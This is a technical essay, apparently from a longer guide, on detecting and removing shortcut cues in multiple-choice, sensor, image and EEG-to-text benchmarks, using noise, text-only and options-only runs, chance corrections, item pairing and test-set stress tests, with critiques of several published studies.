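A rerun would now be much more informative. The researchers have released a balanced subset of 3,000 items, including 572 at Level 1 and 712 at Level 3. This would reduce the standard error of a Level 3 score from about 4.8 points to 1.8, without accounting for shared templates and recordings. Scores also have more room to drop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +11.8% on the subset's Level 1 items, about five standard errors above guessing, and GPT-5.1 scored +29.7% on a sample of its Level 3 items.

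The tester could also avoid marking reasonable answers wrong, at least for some items. The researchers have released a separate set of 102 items with an expert's answers and the code that derives each answer from the sensor readings. They included an item only if they knew of no remaining shortcut. For questions about measurable quantities, the tester could run the same code on the substituted readings and score responses against both the old and new answers. The code is less likely to help with the 12 Level 4 items.

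## Finding items that can be answered from wording alone

The flat scores on the first level of *FactoryBench* didn't prove that its items give away their answers. A benchmark with a large drop in scores can still contain such items, and the size of the drop doesn't show how many, so the tester has to check each item.

### Why the drop can't count them

Suppose model A can answer 30 of 100 four-option items from the wording alone. It uses the data to answer 28 of the other 70 correctly and guesses on the remaining 42, so its expected score is 30 + 28 + 42/4 = 68.5. When noise replaces the data, it still answers the 30 but guesses on the other 70, so its expected score falls to 30 + 70/4 = 47.5. Model B also answers 30 items from the wording, but it uses the data to answer only 7 more. The last row of the table shows model A on a benchmark where the wording doesn't help with any item.

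| | Answered from wording | Read from the data | Real data | Noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 28 | 68.5 | 47.5 | 21 |
| Model B | 30 | 7 | 52.75 | 47.5 | 5.25 |
| Model A, clean benchmark | 0 | 28 | 46 | 25 | 21 |

The two models have very different drops on the same benchmark, and model A has the same drop on two very different benchmarks. If *w* is the share of items that a model answers from wording and *r* the share that it can answer only by reading the data, then

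$$s = w + r + \frac{1-w-r}{4}, \qquad s' = w + \frac{1-w}{4}, \qquad s - s' = \frac{3r}{4},$$

where *s* is the score on real data and *s′* the score on noise. The drop doesn't contain *w* at all.

The score on noise, corrected for chance, estimates the share of items that can be answered from wording alone. Here, a score of 47.5% gives (47.5 − 25)/75 = 30%. With only 100 items, the estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 43%.

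This estimate works only if the noise neither causes wrong answers nor helps the model find right ones. If noise makes model A answer wrongly on 10 of the 30 items it would otherwise get right from the wording, its score falls to 37.5% and the estimate to 17%. Something like this probably happened to ChatTS on the pattern questions of Chen and colleagues, where it scored 45.8% with noise and 59.2% with no series. If those questions all had four options, the two scores would give estimates of 28% and 46%. If model A can instead still read the right answer from the noise on 14 of the other 70 items, its score rises to 58% and the estimate to 44%.

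Even when the assumption holds, 30% does not necessarily mean that 30 items can be answered from wording alone, because wording often rules out some options without determining the answer. If it rules out two of the four options on 90 items, a model guessing among the remaining options gets 45 of those right on average and 2.5 of the other ten, for the same total of 47.5.

### Running each item without its data

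To find the items themselves, the tester runs each one under four conditions, several times each and with several strong models:

1. the original item
2. the item with noise, using a new draw each time
3. the text-only version
4. the options-only version, which leaves out the question as well.

The options-only run helps to locate the cue. If a model can pick the right answer without seeing the question, the options need rewriting. If it can do so only when the question is included, the cue may be in the question or in how the question and options fit together.

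The prompts should differ only in what the tester has removed. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) uses the same layout for both prompts but leaves the question line out of one, including in its worked examples. At that time, language models were known to beat chance when given only the options if the prompt contained worked examples, but not without them. Newer models don't need the examples. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from 1,000 questions in each of three text benchmarks, with no examples, and every model scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers regard these scores as a lower bound because better prompts might raise them.

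The models' written reasoning suggests that much of this success took some skill. The models recalled facts, eliminated options that were false regardless of the question, or worked out the question itself. On ARC, when a model tried to infer the question and then answered correctly, its inferred question matched the real one 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered incorrectly.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore doesn't count an item as flawed if the models inferred its question. This reduces the share of flagged items in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, from 83% to 6%. The exemption makes sense for a benchmark of knowledge, but not for one about sensor readings. If a model reconstructs the question without the readings, the item hasn't tested whether the model can use them.

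A text-only run should use the benchmark's normal prompt with only the non-text input removed. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on two medical and scientific benchmarks. They suspect that the models had learned the benchmarks' patterns or seen some of the test questions in training.

With "right" meaning right more often than luck would explain, the tester can sort the items like this:

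| Real data | Noise | Text-only | Options-only | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model needs something in the data |
| Right | Right | Right | Wrong | The question and options together give the answer away |
| Right | Right | Right | Right | The options alone give it away |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | The noise preserves the answer, or a cue survives in the data's layout |
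| Right | Wrong | Right | Either | The wording is enough, but noise misleads the model |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Either | The data confuse the model, perhaps because of their format |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The item is too hard, or its gold answer is wrong |

The fifth row contains items that appear to depend on the data but can be answered without them. These items are easy to miss in a test that uses noise alone.

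### Allowing for luck

A single correct answer without the data is weak evidence that a question can be answered from its wording alone, because it may be a lucky guess. *MMMU-Pro* (2024), a benchmark of college-level questions with images, instead tested four text-only models ten times each on every question. It counted a model as able to answer a question if the model was right more than five times, and dropped questions that at least three models could answer.

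How well such a rule works depends on how models guess. The table gives the chance that a four-option item with no cue at all gets flagged:

| Rule | New guess on every try | Each model repeats its own guess | All models repeat the same guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right once, for any of three models | 58% | 58% | 25% |
| Right more than five times in ten, for one model | 2% | 25% | 25% |
| The same, for at least three of four models | 0.003% | 5% | 25% |

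If each try is an independent guess, the *MMMU-Pro* rule is almost never wrong. But language models tend to repeat their answers, and different models often have similar biases. Shuffling the options between tries corrects for a preference for option A, but not for a shared preference for the longest option or the most dramatic fault.

In an extreme case, three of the four systems answered "normal" to all of Chen and colleagues' anomaly questions without the series. The three-out-of-four rule would therefore flag all 130 questions about normal series as answerable from wording, although their wording did not distinguish them from the other 155.

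Counting the items on which the models agree on the same wrong answer gives an estimate of how many flags are false, though it can't identify which ones. On four-option items, a shared habit unrelated to the truth should lead the models to a wrong option three times as often as to the gold answer. If at least three models agree on the gold answer for 40 such items and on the same wrong option for 30, about 10 of the 40 are probably luck. On two-option questions, the habit should lead to the right and wrong answers equally often, so the 155 wrong agreements on the anomaly questions are more than enough to explain the 130 right ones as luck.

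### Questions that GPT-4 wrote and could answer blind

*Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series* (Merrill, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to build time-series questions that depend on the series. GPT-4 invented scenarios, wrote code to generate a series for each, and wrote four-option questions about what would change if the scenario were different. Because GPT-4 tended to write questions that ignored the series, the researchers removed the full description of the scenario when generating the questions, but models could still answer most of them without seeing the series.

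They then moved to questions comparing two series and discarded every question that GPT-3.5 could answer without them, almost half of the total. Finally, they took 144 of the remaining questions and added a wrong option that copied the right one with different numbers. These are the accuracies in per cent, without the series and then with them:

| Model | One series | Two series, filtered | Two series, edited options |
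|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 78.4 / 78.8 | 24.7 / 25.2 | 25.6 / 24.3 |
| LLaMA-13B | 82.6 / 82.5 | 26.3 / 25.8 | 25.6 / 25.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.4 / 88.2 | 29.8 / 27.4 | 26.3 / 27.7 |
| GPT-4 | 92.6 / 92.3 | 51.3 / 52.7 | 28.4 / 28.4 |

The filter worked against GPT-3.5 and weaker models, but GPT-4 still got half of the questions right without the series. Merrill and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 recognised the kind of answer it would have generated. The series did contain useful information, since ten data scientists scored 67% on a sample of the two-series questions.

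GPT-3.5 still scored 29.8% on questions it had supposedly failed. Its answers probably varied between runs, which is another reason not to rely on a single try.

The edit brought GPT-4's score close to chance, but this may overstate how well it removed the cue. GPT-4's 51.3% before the edit is what it would score by answering about 35% of items from wording and guessing on the rest. If the edit left it guessing between two similar options on that 35%, it would score about 34%. Its 28.4% after the edit comes from too few questions to rule this out.

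### Motion questions and a disputed result

Divo, Kraus and colleagues (2025), in *QuAnTS*, generated their questions more carefully. The benchmark has 150,000 questions about a simulated person who performs four actions in turn, such as waving or kicking a ball. The data are the positions of 24 joints over 16 seconds. The researchers balanced the 45 types of question and put the right answer in a random position.

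To check for shortcuts, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the questions and answers without the motion data, then tested it on new questions, also without the data. They expected accuracy close to guessing, concluded that the results matched, and reported finding no spurious correlations.

That reading is reasonable for the yes/no questions, where the published precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 55%, but it doesn't fit the three-option questions. The question-only model got 64.5% of those right, almost twice the 33.3% expected from guessing. Corrected for chance, that is 47%, a larger share than in the invented benchmark above.

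The source of the cue isn't clear, but it may be the counting questions. An action can't occur many times in a sequence of four, so "once" is often a good guess. Balancing the question types doesn't prevent this if most questions of one type have the same answer.

Comparing scores with and without the data would have hidden the problem. When the researchers trained the same model on the question and the joint positions written out as text, its accuracy on the three-option questions was 9.7%, largely because it often failed to give a valid answer. People who watched an animation of the movement scored 86.6%, so the data does contain the answers, though many can also be worked out from the wording alone.

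### What 70–80% means for images

The four leading models tested in *Mirage* kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy without the images, but that figure includes lucky guesses. Asadi and colleagues also published the number of questions that three of the models answered correctly without images. For MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, and MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical ones, both with up to five options, the counts allow a rough correction with a chance level of 20%:

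| Benchmark and model | With images (%) | Without images (%) | Ratio | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MicroVQA** | | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47% | 25% |
| **MedXpertQA-MM** | | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49% | 31% |

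For two of the models, more than half of the above-chance score did not come from the images, which is still a serious problem for benchmarks meant to test vision.

Gemini 3 Pro's figures are much lower, and they conflict with another of the paper's claims. Asadi and colleagues write that every model, on every benchmark, scored more points without images than it gained when images were added. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. Its MedXpertQA-MM results also conflict with the claim, by a smaller margin.

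### A failed text-only run doesn't clear an item

Even if no model can answer an item from its text alone, there may still be a shortcut that works only when the data are present. Feng and colleagues built a deliberately absurd example from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. They made three copies of each hypothesis, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with that label. A model that sees only the hypothesis can do no better than chance, even though the answer is written in the premise.

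A second version split the clue into two code words, one in each sentence. Word A in the premise and word B in the hypothesis meant "entailment", while A and F meant "contradiction". Neither sentence alone helped predict the label, so testing each one separately would have missed the clue.

They found a milder version of this in the real dataset. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise, which would rarely help a person, raised the score to 74.6%. So about 15% of the items that had seemed to need the premise needed only one word of it. For example, the word "camera" in the premise was enough to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because children in photographs usually smile at the camera.

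In sensor data, a table's channel names, timestamps and length can hint at the answer. A text-only run removes the whole table, so it can't detect cues that depend on these features. A noise run usually keeps them, so the tester needs both runs.

Some shortcuts also stop working when noise replaces the data. Suppose one robot in a benchmark has a force sensor that always reads 3 newtons too high, and all the collision recordings come from that robot. A model can learn to answer "collision" when the readings start at 5 newtons instead of 2. It will fail both the text-only run and the noise run, so the item will go into the first row of the sorting table, even though the model uses the data only to recognise the robot.

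### A cue in the wording doesn't show that the model used it

A model may still use the data even when it could have answered without them. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs" because they show only that a model might be ignoring the context. Besides the SNLI test described earlier, they edited 300 examples from a related task, in which a new sentence makes a claim more or less likely. They chose examples that a simple model could get right from shallow cues, then changed the claim so that the same new sentence had the opposite effect. The full model gave the new answer about 75% of the time. A model that counted words and short phrases did so only 24.3% of the time, so the edits had not just replaced one obvious cue with another.

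Before any editing, the full model was generally more confident in the right answer than a model that saw only part of the input. The context therefore helped the full model even on examples it could have answered without that context.

The arithmetic at the start may therefore undercount the items on which Model A reads the data. The model reads the data on 28 of the 70 items that require it, or 40%. It may well also do so on 40% of the other 30, for a total of 40 items. Substituting noise can't detect the extra 12, because the wording still gives the right answer, so the score drops by 21 points either way.

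"Answerable from wording" describes an item relative to the models the tester tried. To find out how a model answers such an item, the tester needs data that contradict the wording.

### Rewriting the options

When a model succeeds in an options-only run, it is usually because the right answer looks different from the others. Balepur and colleagues give the example of an ARC question about which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

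For sensor items, the wrong options should have the same length, units, precision and range as the right one. A list of readings near a pump's rated flow is a poor distractor if the question already describes the flow as low.

Rewriting can also damage items. *MMMU-Pro* raised the number of options from four to ten to make guessing harder, and other benchmarks have used language models to write the extra options. The *BenchMarker* audit found that in one of these, MMLU-Pro, the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% in the original benchmark to 17%, and the share with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. One question asked for the change in an element's atomic number. The answer was "zero", but the new distractors included "does not change". Balepur and colleagues also asked three models to fix writing errors in TruthfulQA, and between 56% and 68% of the rewritten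 items had an error that the originals did not.

After rewriting an item, the tester should rerun all four conditions, because an accuracy drop on the real data may mean either that the cue is gone or that the item now has two right answers.

### Balancing and pairing

A benchmark can have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers overall and still let a model answer every question from the wording alone. If the answer to "Is the arm moving?" is always yes and the answer to "Is the gripper open?" is always no, a model can answer both by recognising the template. The answers need to be balanced within each template, and ideally within each combination of template and robot, because the prompt often names the robot.

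Pairing goes further by attaching one question to several recordings that have different answers. The robot-arm question from the beginning would have four recordings: a steady load, a single knock, a gradual increase and continuous vibration. The text is identical in all four items and each option is correct once, so no method that uses only the text can average more than 25%.

Using two recordings takes less work but gives a weaker test. A model that always gives the same answer can get one of the two right, and 50% accuracy is well above chance for a four-option question. Giving credit only when both answers are right fixes this, because a model that repeats its answer then scores zero and a random guesser gets credit for an average of 1 in 16 pairs.

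Feng and colleagues' first artificial dataset was perfectly paired, with every hypothesis appearing once with each label, but it failed because the answer was written in the premise. Similarly, if the four robot recordings have different lengths, or only the faulty ones include an alarm column, pairing will remove the cue from the wording but leave another in the data. The recordings should match in everything except what the question is about.

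Pairing also provides the contradictory data a tester needs to see whether a model follows the readings or the wording. The main difficulty is finding the recordings. This is easy with simulated data, but a factory may not have recordings of both a healthy machine and a faulty one under the same conditions.

### Removing items

Deleting every item that a model can answer without seeing the input is quick and needs no new data, but it is also the repair most likely to distort the results.

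In the *Mirage* paper, Asadi and colleagues used a procedure they call B-Clean, which removes any question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly without images. It removed between 74% and 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. If the three models had guessed independently among five options, at least one would have been right on 49% of the questions, so many of the removed questions may not have been answerable from their wording.

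On the 240 questions left in MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The other two models scored 22% and 23%. These scores are roughly what guessing would produce, but they do not show that the models can barely use microscope images.

The invented benchmark shows one reason. Suppose the tester removes every item that model A gets right on a single text-only try. This removes the 30 items with cues and, on average, 17.5 lucky guesses, leaving 52.5 items. Model A can read the data on 40% of these, or 21. If it repeats its earlier guesses on the rest, it gets them all wrong, because the tester has already removed its correct guesses, so it scores 40%. A new model that reads the data equally well but makes different guesses gets a quarter of the rest right and scores 55%. Asadi and colleagues rightly advise against using the cleaned benchmarks to compare models that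 were used in the cleaning with models that were not.

Filtering also tends to keep items with wrong gold answers, because models seldom choose those answers with or without the data. If 3% of the original 1,042 MicroVQA questions had wrong gold answers and nearly all of them were kept, they would make up about 13% of the 240 that remained.

Removing items can even create a new cue. The three-out-of-four rule would delete all the normal series from Chen and colleagues' anomaly questions. Every remaining answer would be "anomalous", so a model that always gave that answer would score 100%.

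Filters also go out of date. *MMMU-Pro* filtered its questions against text-only models in 2024, but in the *Mirage* tests GPT-5.1 answered 48% of them correctly without the images. Some of those correct answers may come from training data that contained the questions, but even then the filter no longer excludes questions that models can answer without the images.

A change in the ranking of models is weak evidence that the cleaning worked. Asadi and colleagues report changes on two of their three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on both, but ended up only 1.1 points apart on 428 questions and 2.0 points apart on 514, gaps small enough to be chance. *BenchMarker* uses a better test, comparing each cleaned benchmark with random selections of the same number of items. Removing items with shortcuts didn't change the order of the ten models, while removing items with several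 writing errors moved some models by up to two places, more than random removal did.

A tester who has to remove items should use one group of models to choose them and report results for a different group. Keeping the flagged items and reporting their scores separately is often better, because readers can then see how much of the total comes from questions that models can answer without the data.

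## Shortcuts that appear only after training

A model that hasn't been trained on a benchmark's items can exploit only general knowledge and the cues within each item, not the distribution of answers across the benchmark. Suppose thousands of items use the template "What will the flow of pump {name} be in ten seconds?", and each of 20 pumps runs at its own nearly constant rate. A model that hasn't been trained on these items doesn't know that pump P7 delivers about 28 litres a minute. When noise replaces the readings, it has to guess and its score collapses, so the items appear to require the readings. But a model trained on a few hundred of these items can learn each pump's usual flow and answer new questions about P7 correctly even when the readings are noise.

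The question-only model that Divo and colleagues trained on *QuAnTS* probably learned a similar shortcut, since it got almost twice as many three-option questions right as guessing would. Noise tests can miss such shortcuts even in systems with specialised training. Chen and colleagues chose items that did not overlap with their four systems' training data, which is good practice but makes the test unlikely to reveal shortcuts learned from a particular benchmark.

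To find such regularities, the tester has to put noise into the training data as well as the test data. Suppose a system trained on real data scores 70% on real test data and 30% when the tester replaces those data with noise. The 40-point drop shows that this copy depended on its input. The tester then trains a second copy on the same questions and answers, with noise in place of the data, and it scores 65% on new items with noise. A system of this kind can therefore get within 5 points of the full score without any real data. The first copy did much worse on noise because, unlike the second, it had learned to rely on real data.

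### Turning brain recordings into sentences

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Several groups have built systems that try to turn these recordings into the sentence a person was reading. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a well-known design in which one network processes the EEG features for each word and passes the result to BART, a pretrained language model that writes the sentence. They also tried two other language models, PEGASUS and T5.

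The data came from ZuCo, a collection of recordings of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. The researchers split the data by sentence, so that no test sentence appeared in training. They trained each system once on EEG and once on random numbers from a normal distribution, then tested both versions on both kinds of input. The table gives BLEU-1 scores in per cent, which are roughly the share of words in the output that also occur in the correct sentence:

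| Training input | Test input | BART | T5 | BART, teacher forcing | T5, teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.7 | 16.6 | 39.3 | 43.5 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.9 | 15.4 | 39.3 | 43.5 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.1 | 16.0 | 39.7 | 43.5 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.2 | 15.5 | 39.7 | 43.6 |

BART did no better with EEG than with noise in any combination. T5 did about a point better with EEG when it had to write the sentence unaided, but the researchers give no error bars. The 1,407 test samples also overlap heavily. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (Shukla, Torres and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 readers for this part of ZuCo, so the samples probably cover little more than a hundred different sentences. *Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis* (2025), a journal article using the same approach, also reports that many models did as well or better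 on noise.

The last two columns show the effect of *teacher forcing*, which earlier studies used in their evaluations. A language model generates one word (or piece of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the words before it. With teacher forcing, the evaluator supplies the correct preceding words at every step, whatever the model predicted. This is normal in training, but someone using the system to communicate would have no correct words to supply.

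One test sentence was a reviewer's remark that a film was neither particularly good nor a monstrous one. With teacher forcing, the EEG and noise versions of the BART system produced the same string of words, including "good", "but" and "one" in the right places. Teacher forcing supplies the correct preceding words at each step, and a language model can often predict the next word from those without a brain recording. Without teacher forcing, the EEG version produced a statement that a man had been elected to Congress in 1946, and the noise version produced text about a man's education in Virginia.

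Jo and colleagues write that teacher forcing at least tripled performance, but in their tables it multiplied BLEU-1 by 2.6 to 4.6. Removing it makes the test fairer but creates a floor effect, because a fluent sentence on the wrong subject still gets points for words like "the" and "was". The results are good evidence that these systems learned almost nothing from the EEG, but they don't show that EEG contains no information about language.

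### A benchmark on which noise does make a difference

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the ZuCo test with eight models, using noise in both training and testing. Without teacher forcing, each model's BLEU-1 scores on EEG and noise differed by at most 1.3 points. With teacher forcing, all six models with reported results scored slightly higher on noise. The researchers call the EEG and noise scores statistically indistinguishable but don't name a statistical test.

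They think the dataset is part of the problem. A person's EEG changes from day to day, and ZuCo has no repeated readings of the same sentence by the same person across sessions. They therefore recorded two people over eight days for a new benchmark, COFETT. The participants read short Chinese sentences word by word, then recited them silently. They repeated the sentences from the first four days 4 times and those from the last four days 16 times.

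The researchers also changed what the models had to produce. Instead of writing a sentence, each model turns the EEG into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the sentence's meaning. Its score is the correlation between this list and the embedding of the correct sentence. These are the results for four of the models, with a perfect correlation as 100:

| Model | ZuCo, EEG | ZuCo, noise | COFETT, EEG | COFETT, noise |
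|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainBART | 5.98 | 5.96 | 14.92 | 5.96 |
| T5 | 7.21 | 6.31 | 16.88 | 6.31 |
| EEG-Conformer | 1.97 | 1.44 | 9.13 | 1.44 |
| EEGPT | 7.04 | 6.51 | 17.13 | 6.51 |

On COFETT, noise lowers every model's score by at least 60%. But the noise columns for COFETT and ZuCo are identical, including for the other four models. Separate training runs on English and Chinese sentences are very unlikely to produce scores that match to the last digit eight times, so the COFETT column most likely repeats the ZuCo results.

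A system trained on noise could do much better on COFETT than on ZuCo. In the paper's analysis of how performance grows with more data, the test set is the last two of each sentence's 16 repetitions, and the training data include earlier ones. These sentences also cover only two topics. A system that ignored its input and always gave the average embedding of its training sentences might correlate quite well with all of them. If the main results use the same split, the correct noise score for COFETT could be well above 6, and only a noise run on COFETT would show how much of the 17 comes from the EEG.

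The improvement also doesn't extend to written output. When the models wrote sentences on COFETT, BLEU-1 was at most about 0.2 points above the noise score, which again matches the one from ZuCo.

A better control for this benchmark would keep the real recordings but attach them to the wrong sentences. *Brain-to-text*, an earlier study of speech decoding with electrodes on the surface of the brain, used a similar control. For each test phrase, the researchers shifted the training recordings by half their length and left the labels in place. The signals still looked like brain activity and the labels were as frequent as before, but the signals no longer matched the labels. On COFETT, the same control would let a system learn everything about the repeated sentences except which recording belonged to which sentence.

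### Training a text-only model on the test questions

Benchmark makers can also look for learnable shortcuts with no data at all. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, do this for benchmarks of questions about images and videos. Training on the test set would be cheating if the aim were a high score, but here the aim is to find out how much a model can learn from the questions and answers alone. Their *test-set stress test* works like this:

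1. Split the test questions into five groups, called folds.
2. Train a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and gold answers in four of the folds, without the images.
3. Test it on the remaining fold.
4. Repeat until each fold has been the test fold once.
5. Subtract the score that the same model got before training.

Each question also gets a *bias score*. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability that the trained model assigns to the gold answer when the question is in the test fold. The model gets no image and has not been trained on that question's answer. For a numerical question, the score depends on how close the model's answer is to the gold answer.

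The researchers applied the test to VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about videos of rooms, and CV-Bench, which has questions about objects in images. Both use questions generated from templates. Training raised the text-only score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, to about 43%, and by 13.1 points on CV-Bench. The CV-Bench gain is less stable, ranging from about 13 to 18 points across reruns and different ways of dividing the questions.

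MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, gave the opposite result. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, but Qwen2-7B gained little from training. The researchers conclude that models succeed without the images by using knowledge they already have rather than patterns in the test set. A text-only run without training would therefore detect the problem in MMMU but miss most of the one in VSI-Bench.

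Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest on simple features of the questions, which makes the shortcuts easier to see. One VSI-Bench template asks for the longest dimension of an object in centimetres. The forest scored 61.4% on these questions, compared with 29.9% for a baseline that uses answer frequencies, and it relied almost entirely on the average size of that kind of object in the training folds. Dishwashers averaged 90 centimetres with a standard deviation of only 3.4, so a model can estimate their size without the video. The average is much less useful for ceiling lights, which had a mean of 72 centimetres and a standard deviation of 56.

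### What removing the biased questions achieved

The researchers fine-tuned a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates, then tested it with and without the videos. They also tested it on a revised benchmark, VSI-Bench-Debiased, which leaves out 54% of the questions:

| Model and benchmark | With video | Without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, original benchmark | 37.0 | 25.9 | 11.2 |
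| After fine-tuning, original benchmark | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Before fine-tuning, revised benchmark | 31.9 | 20.2 | 11.6 |
| After fine-tuning, revised benchmark | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Fine-tuning raised the score with video by 20 points, but it also raised the score without video by almost 19 points. Most of the gain could therefore have come from learning the usual answers rather than from understanding rooms better.

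The fine-tuned model scored 12.7 points lower on the revised benchmark than on the original without video, and 8.4 points lower with video, so the gap between its scores with and without video widened. Removing the same share of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the widening depended on which questions were removed. But fine-tuning still adds about 12 points without video, so many shortcuts remain.

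These results come from filters and quotas that the researchers wrote by hand for each type of question. Their automatic method, *iterative bias pruning*, removes the questions with the highest bias scores, recalculates the scores for the rest and repeats. Pruning each type of question separately widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points, but when the method ranked all the multiple-choice questions together and all the numerical ones together, removing 1,000 questions left the gap unchanged. On MMMU, pruning was no better than removing questions at random.

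The hand-written filters also changed what the benchmark measures. They removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones. The researchers didn't rerun the stress test on the revised version, so they can't rule out that the removals created new shortcuts.

Bias scores also depend on the model that produces them. The language model selected 200 questions to remove from VSI-Bench and the random forest selected 1,000, but only 68 were on both lists. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 39. The scores are therefore more useful for finding a faulty template than for deciding whether to remove a particular question.

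### Adapting the test to sensor data

Benchmarks like *FactoryBench* also build thousands of questions from a few templates, so the stress test should suit them. The tester would train three copies of the same model: one on the text alone, one on the text with noise in place of the series, and one on the text with the real series. The text-only copy can learn the usual answers. The noise copy can also learn from the timestamps, channel names and length of the series, including the kind of duration cue found in brain recordings. The difference in scores between the noise copy and the real-data copy estimates what the readings add.

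The choice of noise matters more during training than at test time, because a model trained on matched noise can learn to answer from the mean and spread that the noise preserves. This is useful for measuring how well a model can score from those two statistics alone, but a baseline with no information from the readings needs noise with the same fixed mean and spread for every item. The tester should also draw new noise on each pass through the training data, so that the model can't memorise which random numbers go with which answer.

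All the questions about one recording belong in the same fold. Otherwise the model may learn a fact about the recording from one question and use it to answer another. Divo and colleagues follow this rule in *QuAnTS*, where five questions share each series. When Brown and colleagues kept all the VSI-Bench questions about a room together, the random forest's score fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, while the language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. Brain-recording studies have had worse problems with splitting. *Rethinking Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Yin, 2025) found test data leaking into training in all the current methods for splitting data across people. For a factory, the test is worth repeating with all the recordings from each machine in one fold. If the text-only score then drops sharply, the model had probably been learning facts about individual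 machines, such as P7's usual flow.

A much easier check is to predict each numerical answer from the average of the training answers for the same template and machine. The average must leave out the item's own answer. To confirm that it does, Brown and colleagues suggest shuffling the gold answers in the test fold and checking that none of the features change.

If the average works well, the best fix is to collect more varied data, for example by recording P7 at several speeds. Removing every question about a steady pump would also remove the shortcut, but the benchmark would no longer test whether a model can recognise normal operation.

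### Models that never trained on such items

The stress test measures what a model could learn from the questions and answers, which may differ greatly from what a model not trained on the benchmark uses to answer. Suppose a text-only model scores 43% after training on the benchmark, and a general-purpose model scores 45% with the real data but without that training. The similar scores don't show that both models used the same shortcuts. The general-purpose model may have learned roughly how long a dishwasher is, but it could have learned P7's usual flow only if the benchmark or something like it was in its training data. The tester still has to change that model's input at test time to find out what it uses.

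A low stress-test score doesn't rule out shortcuts in the benchmark either. A stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed. Like any text-only run, the stress test also misses shortcuts in the data themselves.

To see whether a trained system takes a shortcut, the tester again needs data that contradict the usual answer. *ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt version of VSI-Bench, creates such data by removing every frame that shows the object a question asks about. If the question is how many chairs are in the room, the correct answer becomes zero, and a model that still answers four is relying on what rooms usually contain. For the pump, the tester could supply a steady series at 45 litres a minute and see whether the system answers 45 or 28.
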